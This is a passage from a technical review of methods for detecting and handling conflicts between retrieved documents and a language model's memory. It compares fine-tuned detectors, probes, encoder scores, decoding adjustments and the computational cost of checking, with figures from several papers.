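Fine-tuning helped less with locating the disputed fact. F1 rose to 0.745, from 0.621 for self-ask prompting and 0.671 for chain-of-thought with its best wording. Recall was now higher than precision, reversing the earlier tendency to answer "no". Because F1 lies between the two, precision was below 0.745, so more than a quarter of the flags were wrong, compared with about a tenth for self-ask prompting.

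The change of subject from political science to geology rules out the explanation that GPT-3.5 did well by remembering facts and names from the training set. Those could help with new political science passages but would hardly help with geology. The training also can't have taught GPT-3.5 much geology, so if it detected the conflicts by recalling geology, it already had that knowledge and the training taught it to use it.

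The test can't show that this is what happened, because the passages on the two subjects differ only in topic. In both, GPT-3.5 wrote the original passages and the researchers altered some of them in the same ways. The edited passages were labelled "yes" and the rest "no". A model that learned to recognise the editing could do so in geology, or in any other subject in the collection, without recalling any facts about it.

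### Edited text or contradicted memory

Entity substitution leaves several kinds of trace. The new name may not fit the grammar or the rest of the sentence. A new date may fall before the subject's birth, which the passage may also give. A shuffled definition can clash with the ordinary meaning of the words in the term it now defines. The model wrote the unaltered passages itself, so they consist of words it found probable.

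This last difference is hard to interpret. If "Vienna" is an improbable word after "The capital of Hungary is", that is because the model has learned the right answer, so a detector that reacts to improbable words is partly using memory. But a word can also be improbable because it is clumsy or rare, and we can't tell from the detector's verdict which reason applies.

The locating test offers a partial check, because it pairs each altered passage with two questions, and only the question about the altered item has the answer "yes". A detector that recognised every edited passage but ignored the question would flag two cases in four when only one was a conflict, giving a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. The fine-tuned model's 0.745 is not far above that. The hypothetical detector would score 1.00 on the noticing test. Wang and colleagues' results, a very high score for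 noticing and a moderate one for locating, are therefore about what one would expect from a model that relies largely on signs of editing. They also fit a model that consults its memory and struggles with test cases that people found unclear, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

Fine-tuning has produced similar shortcuts in other work. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes training models to answer questions that begin with a premise contrary to fact. In a synthetic setting, a model quickly learned to repeat whichever name appeared in the premise. It had trouble learning when the premise mattered to the question and when to use its own knowledge.

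There is also weak evidence that trained detectors catch larger edits more often. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) tested detectors on 400 altered texts, each paired with an image. An ordinary fine-tuned model caught 15.2% of the edits that covered at most 5% of the text and 22.9% of those in the group with the largest edits. The paper's own system caught 35.8% and 52.1%, respectively. However, larger edits may also contain larger falsehoods, and the detectors could compare the text with an image, which a model checking a document against memory can't do.

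Producing true and false documents in the same way can remove the traces of editing. Luo and colleagues had a language model write a supporting document for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, without telling it which was right, so both kinds of document read alike. A detector trained on such pairs could not rely on clumsy substitutions, but it could still learn to recognise false claims in general, because the false document always contradicts the models' memory and the true one never does.

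### Testing with true documents and wrong memories

To test whether a detector compares documents with its own memory, researchers need cases where that memory is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. Asked which illness the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, a model answers "malaria", but a real passage about his life says it was cholera. A detector that consults its memory should flag this passage, while one that looks for edited or false text should let it through, because the passage is true and unaltered.

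| Model's memory | Document | Verdict from consulting memory | Verdict from spotting false or edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera (right) | Cholera, original | No conflict | No conflict |
| Cholera (right) | Malaria, edited | Conflict | Conflict |
| Malaria (wrong) | Cholera, original | Conflict | No conflict |
| Malaria (wrong) | Malaria, edited | No conflict | Conflict |

Both strategies give the same verdicts when the memory is right, so even a perfect score on those cases doesn't show which one the model is using. The fine-tuning experiment by Wang and colleagues includes no cases where an unedited, true document contradicts a wrong memory.

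Documents that contradict a model's memory are plentiful. Kortukov and colleagues took six collections of questions paired with passages that contain the answers. They asked each model the questions without the passages, discarded the ones it got right, and used a second model to remove wrong answers that the passage didn't actually contradict. For Llama2-7B, this left 6,916 conflicts out of 12,836 questions in Natural Questions alone.

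They used this material to measure which answer the models gave, not whether the models reported a conflict. With the passage in the prompt, Llama2-7B switched to the right answer in 77.0% of cases on average, gave a new wrong answer in 21.3%, and kept its old one in 1.6%. A model can switch to the passage's answer without noticing that it had a different one, so these figures don't show how often it would flag the conflict. They do suggest that it would often say nothing about it unless something prompted it to compare the two answers.

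Many test sets leave out cases in which the document is right and the model is out of date. The pipeline in *FIDES* (2026) drops every question that the model answers incorrectly from memory, on the grounds that there is no genuine conflict without a strong memory. This filter accounted for 38% of the pipeline's rejections, more than any other. Luo and colleagues likewise kept only questions their models could answer. Such filtering makes sense for measuring whether a model keeps a correct answer when a document contradicts it.

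A good version of the test would need two precautions. The first is to filter out guesses, since a wrong closed-book answer may be a guess instead of a memory, and then the detector is not wrong to flag no conflict. The consistency filter of Sun and colleagues would help, because a model that answers "malaria" under every wording of a question probably has that answer stored. The second is that the conflict-free cases should be real passages, on questions the model answers correctly. If all the documents are true and natural, the two groups differ only in the model's memory.

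As another check, a researcher could fine-tune a detector from one model and score its verdicts against both that model's labels and those of a second model with different gaps in its knowledge. If the detector scored equally well against both sets, it would not be using its own memory.

Someone who only wants to catch planted falsehoods can use a detector that recognises them by any means, even if it doesn't compare the text with the model's memory, as long as it also works on fluent text with no clumsy edits. The comparison matters a great deal when the document is newer than the model. A detector of false text would not flag a correct new manual, so the user would not learn that the model's other advice about the same software may be out of date.

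### Training a model to write out its judgements

A detector trained to answer "yes" or "no" doesn't explain its answers. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to write a structured account of their documents before answering. The paper covers conflicts between documents and explicitly excludes conflicts with the model's memory, but it tests in detail whether fine-tuning can make a model check for conflicts routinely.

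Each training example shows the model a question, several retrieved documents and a three-part response to imitate. The first part labels each document (supports, partially supports or irrelevant), states its key fact and rates its source. The second part assigns the set of documents to one of Cattan and colleagues' five categories of conflict. The third part is either an answer with a citation for each sentence or, if the evidence is insufficient, a fixed phrase refusing to answer.

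A committee of language models labeled the examples. On a sample of 100 documents, its labels matched those of most human reviewers 92% of the time. The dataset has 862 examples for training, 81 for deciding when to stop training, and 736 for the final test. Both sides of every conflict are in the prompt, so the labels don't depend on any model's memory, and the same examples can train different models.

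Mishra and colleagues used a cheap form of fine-tuning called QLoRA. It stores the original weights in compressed form and leaves them unchanged, and trains only a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many.

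They trained and tested the models with prompts of three lengths. The longest (1,965 words) explains all the categories and how to apply them, the middle one (195 words) only outlines the format, and the shortest (40 words of instructions) mentions neither the categories nor the three-part response. The table compares each model before and after training, with the longest and shortest prompts. "Refusal" is the F1 score for declining to answer when the documents are insufficient, and "grounding" is the share of claims supported by a suitable document that the response cites.

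| Model | Refusal, 1,965 words | Refusal, 40 words | Grounding, 1,965 words | Grounding, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.911 | 0.031 → 0.881 | 0.617 → 0.838 | 0.031 → 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 → 0.905 | 0.015 → 0.911 | 0.851 → 0.812 | 0.108 → 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 → 0.926 | 0.015 → 0.934 | 0.705 → 0.852 | 0.074 → 0.857 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.352 → 0.826 | 0.000 → 0.839 | 0.624 → 0.796 | 0.079 → 0.792 |

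The trained models scored almost the same with a 40-word prompt as with a 1,965-word one. This matters for flagging contradictions because users rarely ask for a check, and a model trained to check doesn't need to be asked. The untrained models' very low grounding scores with the short prompt are less meaningful, because that prompt doesn't describe the citation format and uncited claims don't count as grounded.

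Training mostly improved the models' decisions about when to refuse. A separate score measures whether the response suits the kind of conflict, for instance by presenting both sides of a contested question. Training changed this score by between −0.03 and +0.13, and the automatic judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers on it (a kappa of 0.41). Giving the trained models the correct conflict category raised it by only 0.013. Answer correctness did not improve consistently either, rising in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *From Facts to Conclusions*, which describes the same three stages on a smaller set of 539 queries, reported a jump in answer correctness from 0.069 to 0.883 for a Qwen model. The results on the larger benchmark give no reason to expect correctness gains of that size.

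Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same examples with the written judgements removed, leaving only the final responses. With the 40-word prompt, these models did worse on every measure, especially in refusing questions they should have answered. The judgements therefore help, but it isn't clear that their three-part structure is the reason. The full examples also identify the relevant documents and the kind of conflict they contain, and Mishra and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the same information would work as well in another form. Models trained on the full examples produce outputs about ten times longer than those of the models trained on final responses alone.

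The method could extend to memory if the model first wrote its closed-book answer and then judged it as one more document, but the labels would again apply to only one model. *ConflictRAG* uses a classifier trained on 3,000 pairs of passages only for conflicts between documents, and detects conflicts with memory by prompting a model to compare two answers.

### Training that changes the answer without a warning

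Much of the fine-tuning work on conflicts aims at the right answer instead of a warning. Li and colleagues call their method knowledge-aware fine-tuning. It teaches the model to follow a relevant document even when it contradicts memory, and to answer from memory when the document is irrelevant. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one and $a_{\text{document}}$ the document's answer, the training targets are

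$$M'(q, c) = \begin{cases} a_{\text{document}} & \text{if } c \text{ contains an answer to } q \\ M(q) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

In one test question, the model must name the rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, using a passage altered to name the Rolling Stones. The original model answers "Pink Floyd", while the fine-tuned one answers "The Rolling Stones (from context)". The note in brackets is part of the training format and shows where the answer came from. But the model adds the same note when the document agrees with its memory, so a reader can't use it to detect a conflict.

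The method works well by its own standard. Google's PaLM 540B, the largest model in the study, followed contradictory documents 24 times as often after knowledge-aware fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning. This effect would apply to false documents as much as to correct ones, and users would get less warning than before because the model would drop a correct memory more readily.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) pushes in the other direction with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward here depends on whether the answer is correct. Within a group of answers, each one's advantage is

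$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward.

The model answers each question both with and without the document. Training then pools the two sets of answers, scoring the ones from memory again as if the model had given them with the document in the prompt. If four answers from memory are right and get a reward of 1, while four based on a false document are wrong and get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers from memory have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training therefore makes the remembered answer more likely even when the false document is present. It also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, because documents are usually helpful and the model would otherwise learn to ignore its memory.

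The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on single-step questions, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning that always includes the document.

| Memory | Document | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8.6 | 11.9 |

On two sets of more complicated questions, the gain was over 30 points when the model's memory was right and the document was wrong. The split also includes questions where the memory is wrong and the document is right, which a test of detection needs too. However, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that silently rejects a false document gets the same reward as one that says the document is wrong. The same procedure could also reward a correct verdict on the conflict, but this would require labels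 for the current model's memory.

Training a model to assert things it believes are false can also harm its performance. *KaFT* (2025), a different method from knowledge-aware fine-tuning despite its name, reports that training on answers that strongly conflicted with a model's knowledge severely reduced performance. It therefore gives training examples different weights depending on how much they conflict with that knowledge. Training for detection may avoid some of this harm, because the model learns to report the conflict instead of giving the false claim as its answer.

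### Mixing conflicting and sound examples

If every document in a training set contradicted the model's memory, the model could learn to answer "yes" without reading anything. The loss shows how strong this temptation is. Let $\pi$ be the share of training documents with a conflict. A model that ignores the document does best by always answering "yes" with probability $\pi$, which gives an average loss of

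$$H(\pi) = -\pi \log \pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi)$$

A detector that ignores the document and always predicts the share of conflicts in the training data has a cross-entropy loss of zero if every document contains a conflict, so training has nothing left to correct. If 99% contain one, the loss is 0.056, and learning to tell the documents apart could reduce it by at most that much. The loss is highest, at 0.693, when half the documents contain conflicts. Reading the document can therefore reduce the loss most when the mix is even, which is why Wang and colleagues' pairing of each altered passage with its original is a sensible design. The best training mix need not match the share of conflicts in use, and a detector trained on an even mix may flag too many documents where conflicts are rare.

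Tests should also include examples without contradictions. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) fine-tuned models to notice when a caption contradicts an image, and raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 0% to 77%. Every item in the benchmark contains a contradiction, so a model that always chose "conflicting information" would score 100%. The accuracy figure therefore can't show how much of the gain is real detection.

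In experiments, the mix of training examples affected whether models relied on their memory or the provided documents. Li and colleagues reduced each kind of training example in turn. With fewer altered passages, the model followed contradictory documents less often, and with fewer irrelevant passages, irrelevant passages misled it more often. *Resisting Contextual Interference* varied the ratio of correct to misleading documents during training and measured accuracy on multi-step questions with each kind of document. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.7% with correct documents and 13.5% with misleading ones.

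| Correct : misleading in training | Ordinary reinforcement learning: correct / misleading (%) | Knowledgeable-R1: correct / misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 73.6 / 14.3 | 72.1 / 17.3 |
| 75 : 25 | 74.9 / 20.0 | 73.8 / 29.3 |
| 50 : 50 | 77.6 / 26.9 | 75.1 / 43.9 |

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* takes the first row as evidence that the method learns when to distrust a document, not just how often documents are wrong. But the effect in that row is small, less than four points above the untrained model. Resistance grew steadily with the share of misleading documents, and accuracy with correct documents did not fall.

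The consistent and conflicting examples in a detector's training set should be similar in style as well as equal in number. If the conflicting examples contain awkward sentences, unusual names, and edited passages, the consistent ones should too, with edits that don't make the passages false. The consistent examples should also include true statements worded differently from the model's own writing. Otherwise the detector may learn to flag whatever is unfamiliar.

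## Passing the signal of a separate detector to the model

A prompted or fine-tuned model has to find the contradiction and write the answer at the same time. Some researchers instead use a separate detector to find the contradiction, such as a small classifier, a pair of text encoders or an extra call to a language model. They pass the detector's output to the answering model as a number, a marker in the text or a written note, and prompt or train the model to act on it.

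A developer can test a separate detector alone and change its threshold without retraining the model. But the user won't hear about a conflict if the detector misses it or the model doesn't mention it. If the detector catches a share $r$ of the conflicts and the model mentions a share $m$ of the ones it receives, the user hears about a share $r \times m$. With $r = 0.85$ and $m = 0.60$, that is only 51%. Several systems use the signal only to change the answer, so $m$ is zero however good the detector is.

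### Three scores in front of the prompt

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR). Its detector uses encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar texts have similar vectors. An ordinary encoder gives "The capital of Hungary is Budapest" and "The capital of Hungary is Vienna" similar vectors because they share a topic and most of their words. TCR therefore trains one encoder for topic and another for facts.

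The training data come from Wikidata. For each true statement, GPT-4o supplied paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements. Contrastive training then pulls some of these towards the original and pushes the rest away, by minimising

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{s' \in \text{pulled}} e^{\text{sim}(z(s),\, z(s'))/\tau}}{\sum_{s' \in \text{all}} e^{\text{sim}(z(s),\, z(s'))/\tau}}$$

where $z(s)$ is the vector of statement $s$, sim is the similarity of two vectors, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The topic encoder pulls in both paraphrases and contradictions, while the factual encoder pulls in only paraphrases. (The formulas in the paper lack the minus sign and the logarithm. Minimising them as printed would push matching statements apart, so this is presumably a slip.)

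For a question $q$ and a document $c$, TCR computes three scores:

$$\sigma_{\text{topic}} = \text{sim}(z_{\text{topic}}(q), z_{\text{topic}}(c)) \qquad \sigma_{\text{fact}} = \text{sim}(z_{\text{fact}}(q), z_{\text{fact}}(c)) \qquad \sigma_{\text{answer}} = A(q;\theta)$$

The last score estimates whether the model can answer the question unaided. A small network converts the three scores into a form the model can take as input. TCR places the result in front of the prompt, along with 20 *soft tokens*, which are trained vectors used in place of words that don't correspond to any actual words. Training changes only these additions, not the model's own weights. The model never receives a written statement that the document contradicts its memory.

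Ye and colleagues tested detection with Llama-3-8B on their own Wikidata dataset. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random conflict above a random case without a conflict.

| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 71.2 | 0.779 |
| Knowledge-aware fine-tuning | 73.5 | 0.801 |
| IRCAN (reweights selected neurons) | 79.1 | 0.845 |
| TCR | 84.3 | 0.901 |

This comparison favors TCR because its encoders learned from contradictions built from the same database. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning is also a weak baseline, since it teaches a model which answer to give rather than how to detect conflicts.

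### Whether the factual score involves the model's memory

Ye and colleagues present TCR as work on conflicts between documents and memory, and Mishra and colleagues list it that way too. However, the topic and factual scores compare the document with the question, and neither uses the model's weights. TCR's boundary for detecting a conflict is a topic score above 0.65 and a factual score below 0.40, so it doesn't use the answerability score.

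Suppose someone asks which country holds the men's football World Cup and supplies a page that names Spain. One model has Argentina stored in its memory, another has Spain, and both have the same confidence in their answers. The page contradicts the first model's memory and agrees with the second's. The topic and factual scores are identical for both models because the encoders receive only the question and the page. The answerability score is also identical if it measures only a model's confidence. In that case, no rule that uses only these three numbers can give the right verdict for both models.

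It's also unclear what the factual score can detect when one of its inputs is a question. During training, the factual encoder compares two statements, which is a sensible way to find a contradiction. A question makes no claim, so a page naming Spain and a page naming Argentina are equally consistent with it. If the encoder scores the two pages differently, the difference has to come from the style of the text or from facts the encoder has learned. In the second case, the score would measure disagreement with the encoder's memory rather than the model's. Replacing the question with the model's closed-book answer, written as a statement, would let the encoder compare the page with the model's memory, but Ye and colleagues did not try this.

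The answerability score does depend on the model, but the method behind it was developed for a different problem. Ye and colleagues take it from Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023). *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* gave models a question with a passage and trained a linear classifier on their activations to tell whether the passage contained the answer. A passage can contain the answer whether or not the model could answer without it. TCR's formula uses only the question, so Ye and colleagues must have adapted the method. Even a perfectly accurate score would show only whether the model has an answer, not what the answer is.

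The language model may still make the comparison itself, since it has both the document and its own memory. The scores could then be a useful general hint about how much to trust each, but they would not themselves detect a context-memory conflict.

### What TCR does to the answers

The answerability score strongly affects the model's behaviour. The model replaced its remembered answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the score was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. This protects a model from false documents on subjects it knows. It also suggests that a model confident in an outdated answer would usually keep it, without showing the user the newer answer or a warning.

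Ye and colleagues report that TCR helps models correct gaps in their knowledge and resist misleading documents. On questions adapted from TriviaQA, it raised Llama-3-8B's rate of recovering from knowledge gaps from 42.4% to 69.2%. The results for misleading documents are reported inconsistently. According to the abstract, TCR cuts by 29.3 points the rate at which these documents override the model, and the results table labels this measure "lower is better". But in the table, the measure rises from 19.5 to 61.9 for the same model, and by 36.6 to 43.0 points across all the models and datasets. The label is probably backwards, since the table bolds the highest values as the best. Even so, no difference in the table equals 29.3 points.

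TCR is meant to resist misleading documents, but it did worse than an ordinary prompt in an outside test. *Don't Pick a Winner* retrained TCR on Llama-3.1-8B, after fixing three faults in the released code, and scored its answers by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. On GRACE, the benchmark with four versions of each set of facts, TCR scored 17.0 and the ordinary prompt 27.5. When the retrieved fact was wrong, TCR scored about −41 and the ordinary prompt −19.1. On ClashEval, where most documents contain alterations, the scores work out at about −55 for TCR and −40 for the ordinary prompt. No trained version of TCR had been released, and the retraining used data from a different generator, so the original might do better.

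A TCR user receives only a changed answer. A developer could display the three scores next to it, and Ye and colleagues found that their conflict score correlated fairly well with human judgements (0.69 on average). But the reader still could not tell from a low factual score which sentence is in dispute or what the model remembers.

### Marking the disputed statements

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, which takes its signal from the model's own activations. It uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from those activations. The system has three steps:

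1. GPT-4o splits the document into statements of one fact each, and the system keeps the ten most similar to the question.
2. The model reads each statement separately, and the probe labels the resulting activations as agreeing or conflicting with the model's memory. The system puts special conflict markers around each statement that the probe labels as conflicting.
3. A fine-tuned version of the model answers from the marked text.

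The fine-tuning teaches the model to attend to what is between the markers. An attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much the model draws on word $j$ when it processes word $i$. If $P$ is the set of pairs in which $j$ belongs to a marked statement, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

The second term falls as the model pays more attention to the marked words. It helps only when its weight $\lambda$ is small. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 64.4% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20.1% with $\lambda = 0.7$, presumably because the model then paid too little attention to the question and the rest of the text.

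The table shows the effect of removing each component from the system with Llama-3.1-8B. F1 here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the expected answer, not how well the system detects conflicts.

| Version | FaithEval | ConFiQA, single-step | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.4 | 93.1 | 68.4 |
| Without splitting and filtering | 62.1 | 88.5 | 59.2 |
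| Without the probe | 61.7 | 87.6 | 58.1 |
| Without the attention term | 61.5 | 87.5 | 58.2 |

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* calls the probe the most important of its three components, but with Llama all three matter about equally. Removing the probe also leaves the attention term with nothing to act on, so the result without the probe reflects the loss of both.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the signal itself matters. The researchers varied only the quality of the probe. With no probe, the answers scored 61.7. A probe that guessed at random lowered this to 60.3, so markers in arbitrary places don't help. A weak probe with 56.4% accuracy raised the score to 65.7, and the standard one with 86.7% accuracy raised it to 74.4. A separate comparison suggests that the markers also help without special training. A prompted model scored 62.5 with them, and an unmodified model scored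 45.2 without them.

### Learning conflicts from edited facts

The researchers trained the probe on pairs of statements, one that agrees with the model's memory and one that conflicts with it. They took 1,000 examples from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built for testing methods that edit facts in a model's weights. In one example, the edit changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt. They treated the original fact as agreeing with the model's memory and the edited one as conflicting with it.

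| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

The table shows the probe's accuracy on its training data and on three question-answering datasets outside its training data. Accuracy is 10 to 17 points lower on those three but still well above chance, if those datasets are balanced. The paper reports neither precision nor recall, so the probe's false-alarm rate is unknown.

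These labels describe what a model is expected to remember, which may differ from what the probed model does remember. Zhong and colleagues kept only facts that an older model, GPT-J, could recall. A second model they tested, Vicuna-7B, recalled every fact in only 62.4% of the examples. Each example has two to four facts, so the share of individual facts recalled would be higher. MQuAKE also includes real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. For a model trained after such a change, the labels on those facts would be reversed.

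In the part with invented edits, the agreeing statements are true and the conflicting ones are nearly all false. A probe could therefore score well by recognising statements that the model represents as false, or odd combinations such as James Watt and a robot film. Unlike TCR's encoders, a probe can at least give different results for different models, because its input is each model's own activations. Testing whether it does would require cases in which a true document contradicts a wrong memory, the same cases that separate the two explanations for fine-tuned detectors.

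### A detected conflict without a warning

ProbeRAG is meant to make the model follow the document. The researchers fine-tuned the model mostly on documents that contradict its knowledge, with the document's answer as the target, and the tests reward the same behaviour.

In one example from the paper, the model is asked what engineers will most likely gain from testing model buildings under earthquake conditions. The document says the main benefit is faster construction, whereas the model's memory associates such tests with safety. The probe correctly marked two statements about construction speed as conflicting. The model then answered "Buildings will be built faster," with no warning. The system had located the disputed sentences, which is the hard part of producing a useful flag, but it used that information to make the model repeat them. A user with a false document would therefore be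 worse off than with no detector.

A developer could instead show the marked statements to the user. This would require no further training and would locate the contradiction more precisely than most prompts do. However, if the probe labels 87.5% of statements correctly and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label among ten statements is about 74%. The user would also need the model's remembered answer, which the probe doesn't supply.

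### Detectors that change the choice of words

A signal can also act on the probabilities from which the model picks each word. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, train a classifier on the model's attention weights to predict whether there is a conflict. If it predicts none, the model writes as usual. Otherwise the system scores each possible next word by

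$$(1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{with document}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{without document}}$$

where the two $s$ values are the model's scores for the word. This favours words that the document makes more likely.

On the paper's own benchmark with Llama2-7B, the classifier was right 84.7% of the time and the system answered 81.1% of the questions correctly. When the researchers used no detector and applied the formula to every question, accuracy was 78.6%, or 2.5 points lower. When they replaced the classifier's verdicts with random ones, accuracy was 71.5%, which is 7.1 points lower than with no detector.

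*When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a similar correction that can favour either the document or the model's memory. It compares the word probabilities under an instruction to follow the document with those from three closed-book prompts. When they differ, it shifts the answer towards whichever source seems more reliable. Both systems measure something close to a context-memory conflict while generating the answer, but the user receives only the changed answer.

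### Conflict notes in the answer

*ConflictRAG* is the only system here that passes its signal to the user. Its main detector looks for contradictions between retrieved documents. Five documents make ten pairs, and asking a language model about each pair takes a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages.

In the first stage, an encoder turns each document, joined to the question, into a vector of 384 numbers. For each pair of documents, the system joins the two vectors, their absolute differences and their element-by-element products into one list of 1,536 numbers. One small network uses this list to decide whether the documents conflict, and another classifies the pair as having no conflict or a factual, temporal or opinion conflict. If the first network's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini judges the pair in a second stage.

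| Detector | Accuracy | Time | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 95.1% | 2.34 s | $34.00 |
| Small networks only | 89.2% | 0.12 s | $0.00 |
| Both stages | 90.8% | 0.85 s | $12.80 |

The two stages cost about 2.6 cents per question, compared with 6.8 cents for the language model alone. The system reaches an F1 of 88.7, with a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 85.6%. But the second stage handles 27% of the pairs and adds only 1.6 points of accuracy over the small networks. Many of the remaining errors seem to be cases in which the networks are wrong with high confidence, and those never reach the language model.

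What the system does next depends on the type of conflict. For a conflict of opinion it presents all sides, and for a temporal one it prefers the latest source and mentions the change. For a factual conflict it ranks the documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The weight of each criterion is

$$w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}$$

where $E_j$ is the entropy of the documents' scores on criterion $j$, which is highest when all of them score the same. A criterion therefore counts for more if it separates the documents, whether or not it separates true ones from false ones. In practice this picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual cases, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly.

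GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer with notes on the conflicts, the sources, and a statement of confidence. On the paper's benchmark of planted conflicts, 71.4% of the answers were correct, versus 65.3% with a structured chain-of-thought prompt. Leaving out the notes lowered correctness by only 1.3 points but cut a language model's rating of the answers' transparency from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. So the notes warn the reader, apparently without making the answers worse.

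The paper also proposes a composite measure, the Conflict-Aware RAG Score (CARS):

$$\text{CARS} = 0.35 \cdot \text{correctness} + 0.25 \cdot \text{detection F1} + 0.25 \cdot \text{resolution} + 0.15 \cdot \text{source fidelity}$$

Its creators acknowledge that it favours systems with explicit conflict modules and treat it only as a diagnostic tool. On the planted conflicts, ConflictRAG scored 0.718 and the chain-of-thought prompt 0.451, a gap of 0.27. The difference in correctness accounts for about 0.02 of that gap (0.35 × 0.061). Nearly all of the rest comes from the parts of the metric that reward a system for detecting and handling conflicts in the expected way.

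ConflictRAG uses a separate check for conflicts with memory, which compares the model's closed-book answer with its answer from the documents. On 100 examples, the check had an accuracy of 81%, a precision of 84% and a recall of 77%, though with so few examples the accuracy could be off by about 8 points either way. The check misses a conflict when the model ignores a contradictory document and repeats what it remembers, because the two answers then agree.

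The paper doesn't mention telling the user when the system rejects the model's remembered answer. The system therefore warns the user when two documents contradict each other, but may change its answer without a warning when a document contradicts the model's memory.

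## What checking costs: computation, false alarms and accuracy on sound documents

A check takes computation whether or not the document contains a conflict. On a sound document, it can also raise a false alarm or lead the model to reject a correct answer. Checking helps only when a document contains a conflict, so whether it is worthwhile depends largely on the share of documents that do.

### Computation and delay

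Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) warn in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* that sentence-by-sentence checks, such as the four-step prompt of Wang and colleagues, may be too slow for practical use. They give no timings, and their alternative is a probe that adds almost no computation.

*Don't Pick a Winner* gives timings for a comparable procedure, in which the model writes notes from memory about the retrieved facts and then answers in two parts. The timings come from 40 questions, run one at a time on an otherwise idle processor. A token is a word or a piece of one.

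| Step | Tokens read (Qwen) | Tokens written (Qwen) | Seconds (Qwen) | Seconds (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer from the document | 296 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| One set of notes | 304 | 342 | 2.38 | 3.04 |
| Five more sets, sampled together | 304 | 1,638 | 3.86 | 4.05 |
| Verifying the notes | 649 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Two-part answer | 577 | 134 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Whole system | 2,221 | 2,129 | 5.16 | 6.34 |

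The whole system takes less time than the sum of its steps because some of them run at once.

Most of the delay comes from generating text. With Qwen, the first set of notes takes 34 times as long as the plain answer, even though their prompts are almost the same length, because the notes run to 342 tokens instead of 5. Verifying the notes takes seven or eight calls but adds only about a quarter of a second, because each call produces a single token. A sentence-by-sentence check is therefore slow mainly when the model has to write out its reasoning about each sentence, as the four-step prompt requires.

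The system takes over 70 times as long as the plain answer with Qwen and over 20 times as long with Llama. The plain answer is only a few words long, so the ratio would be much smaller for a task that already requires several paragraphs.

Repeated sampling adds more computation than delay. The five extra sets of notes contain nearly five times as much text as the first but take only 1.6 times as long, because the processor generates them in parallel. A customer who pays by the token still pays for all five. In this system, the samples raised the score by 3 to 4 points. Voting over five samples barely helped GPT-3.5 notice conflicts, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their test of giving both answers, partly because of the cost.

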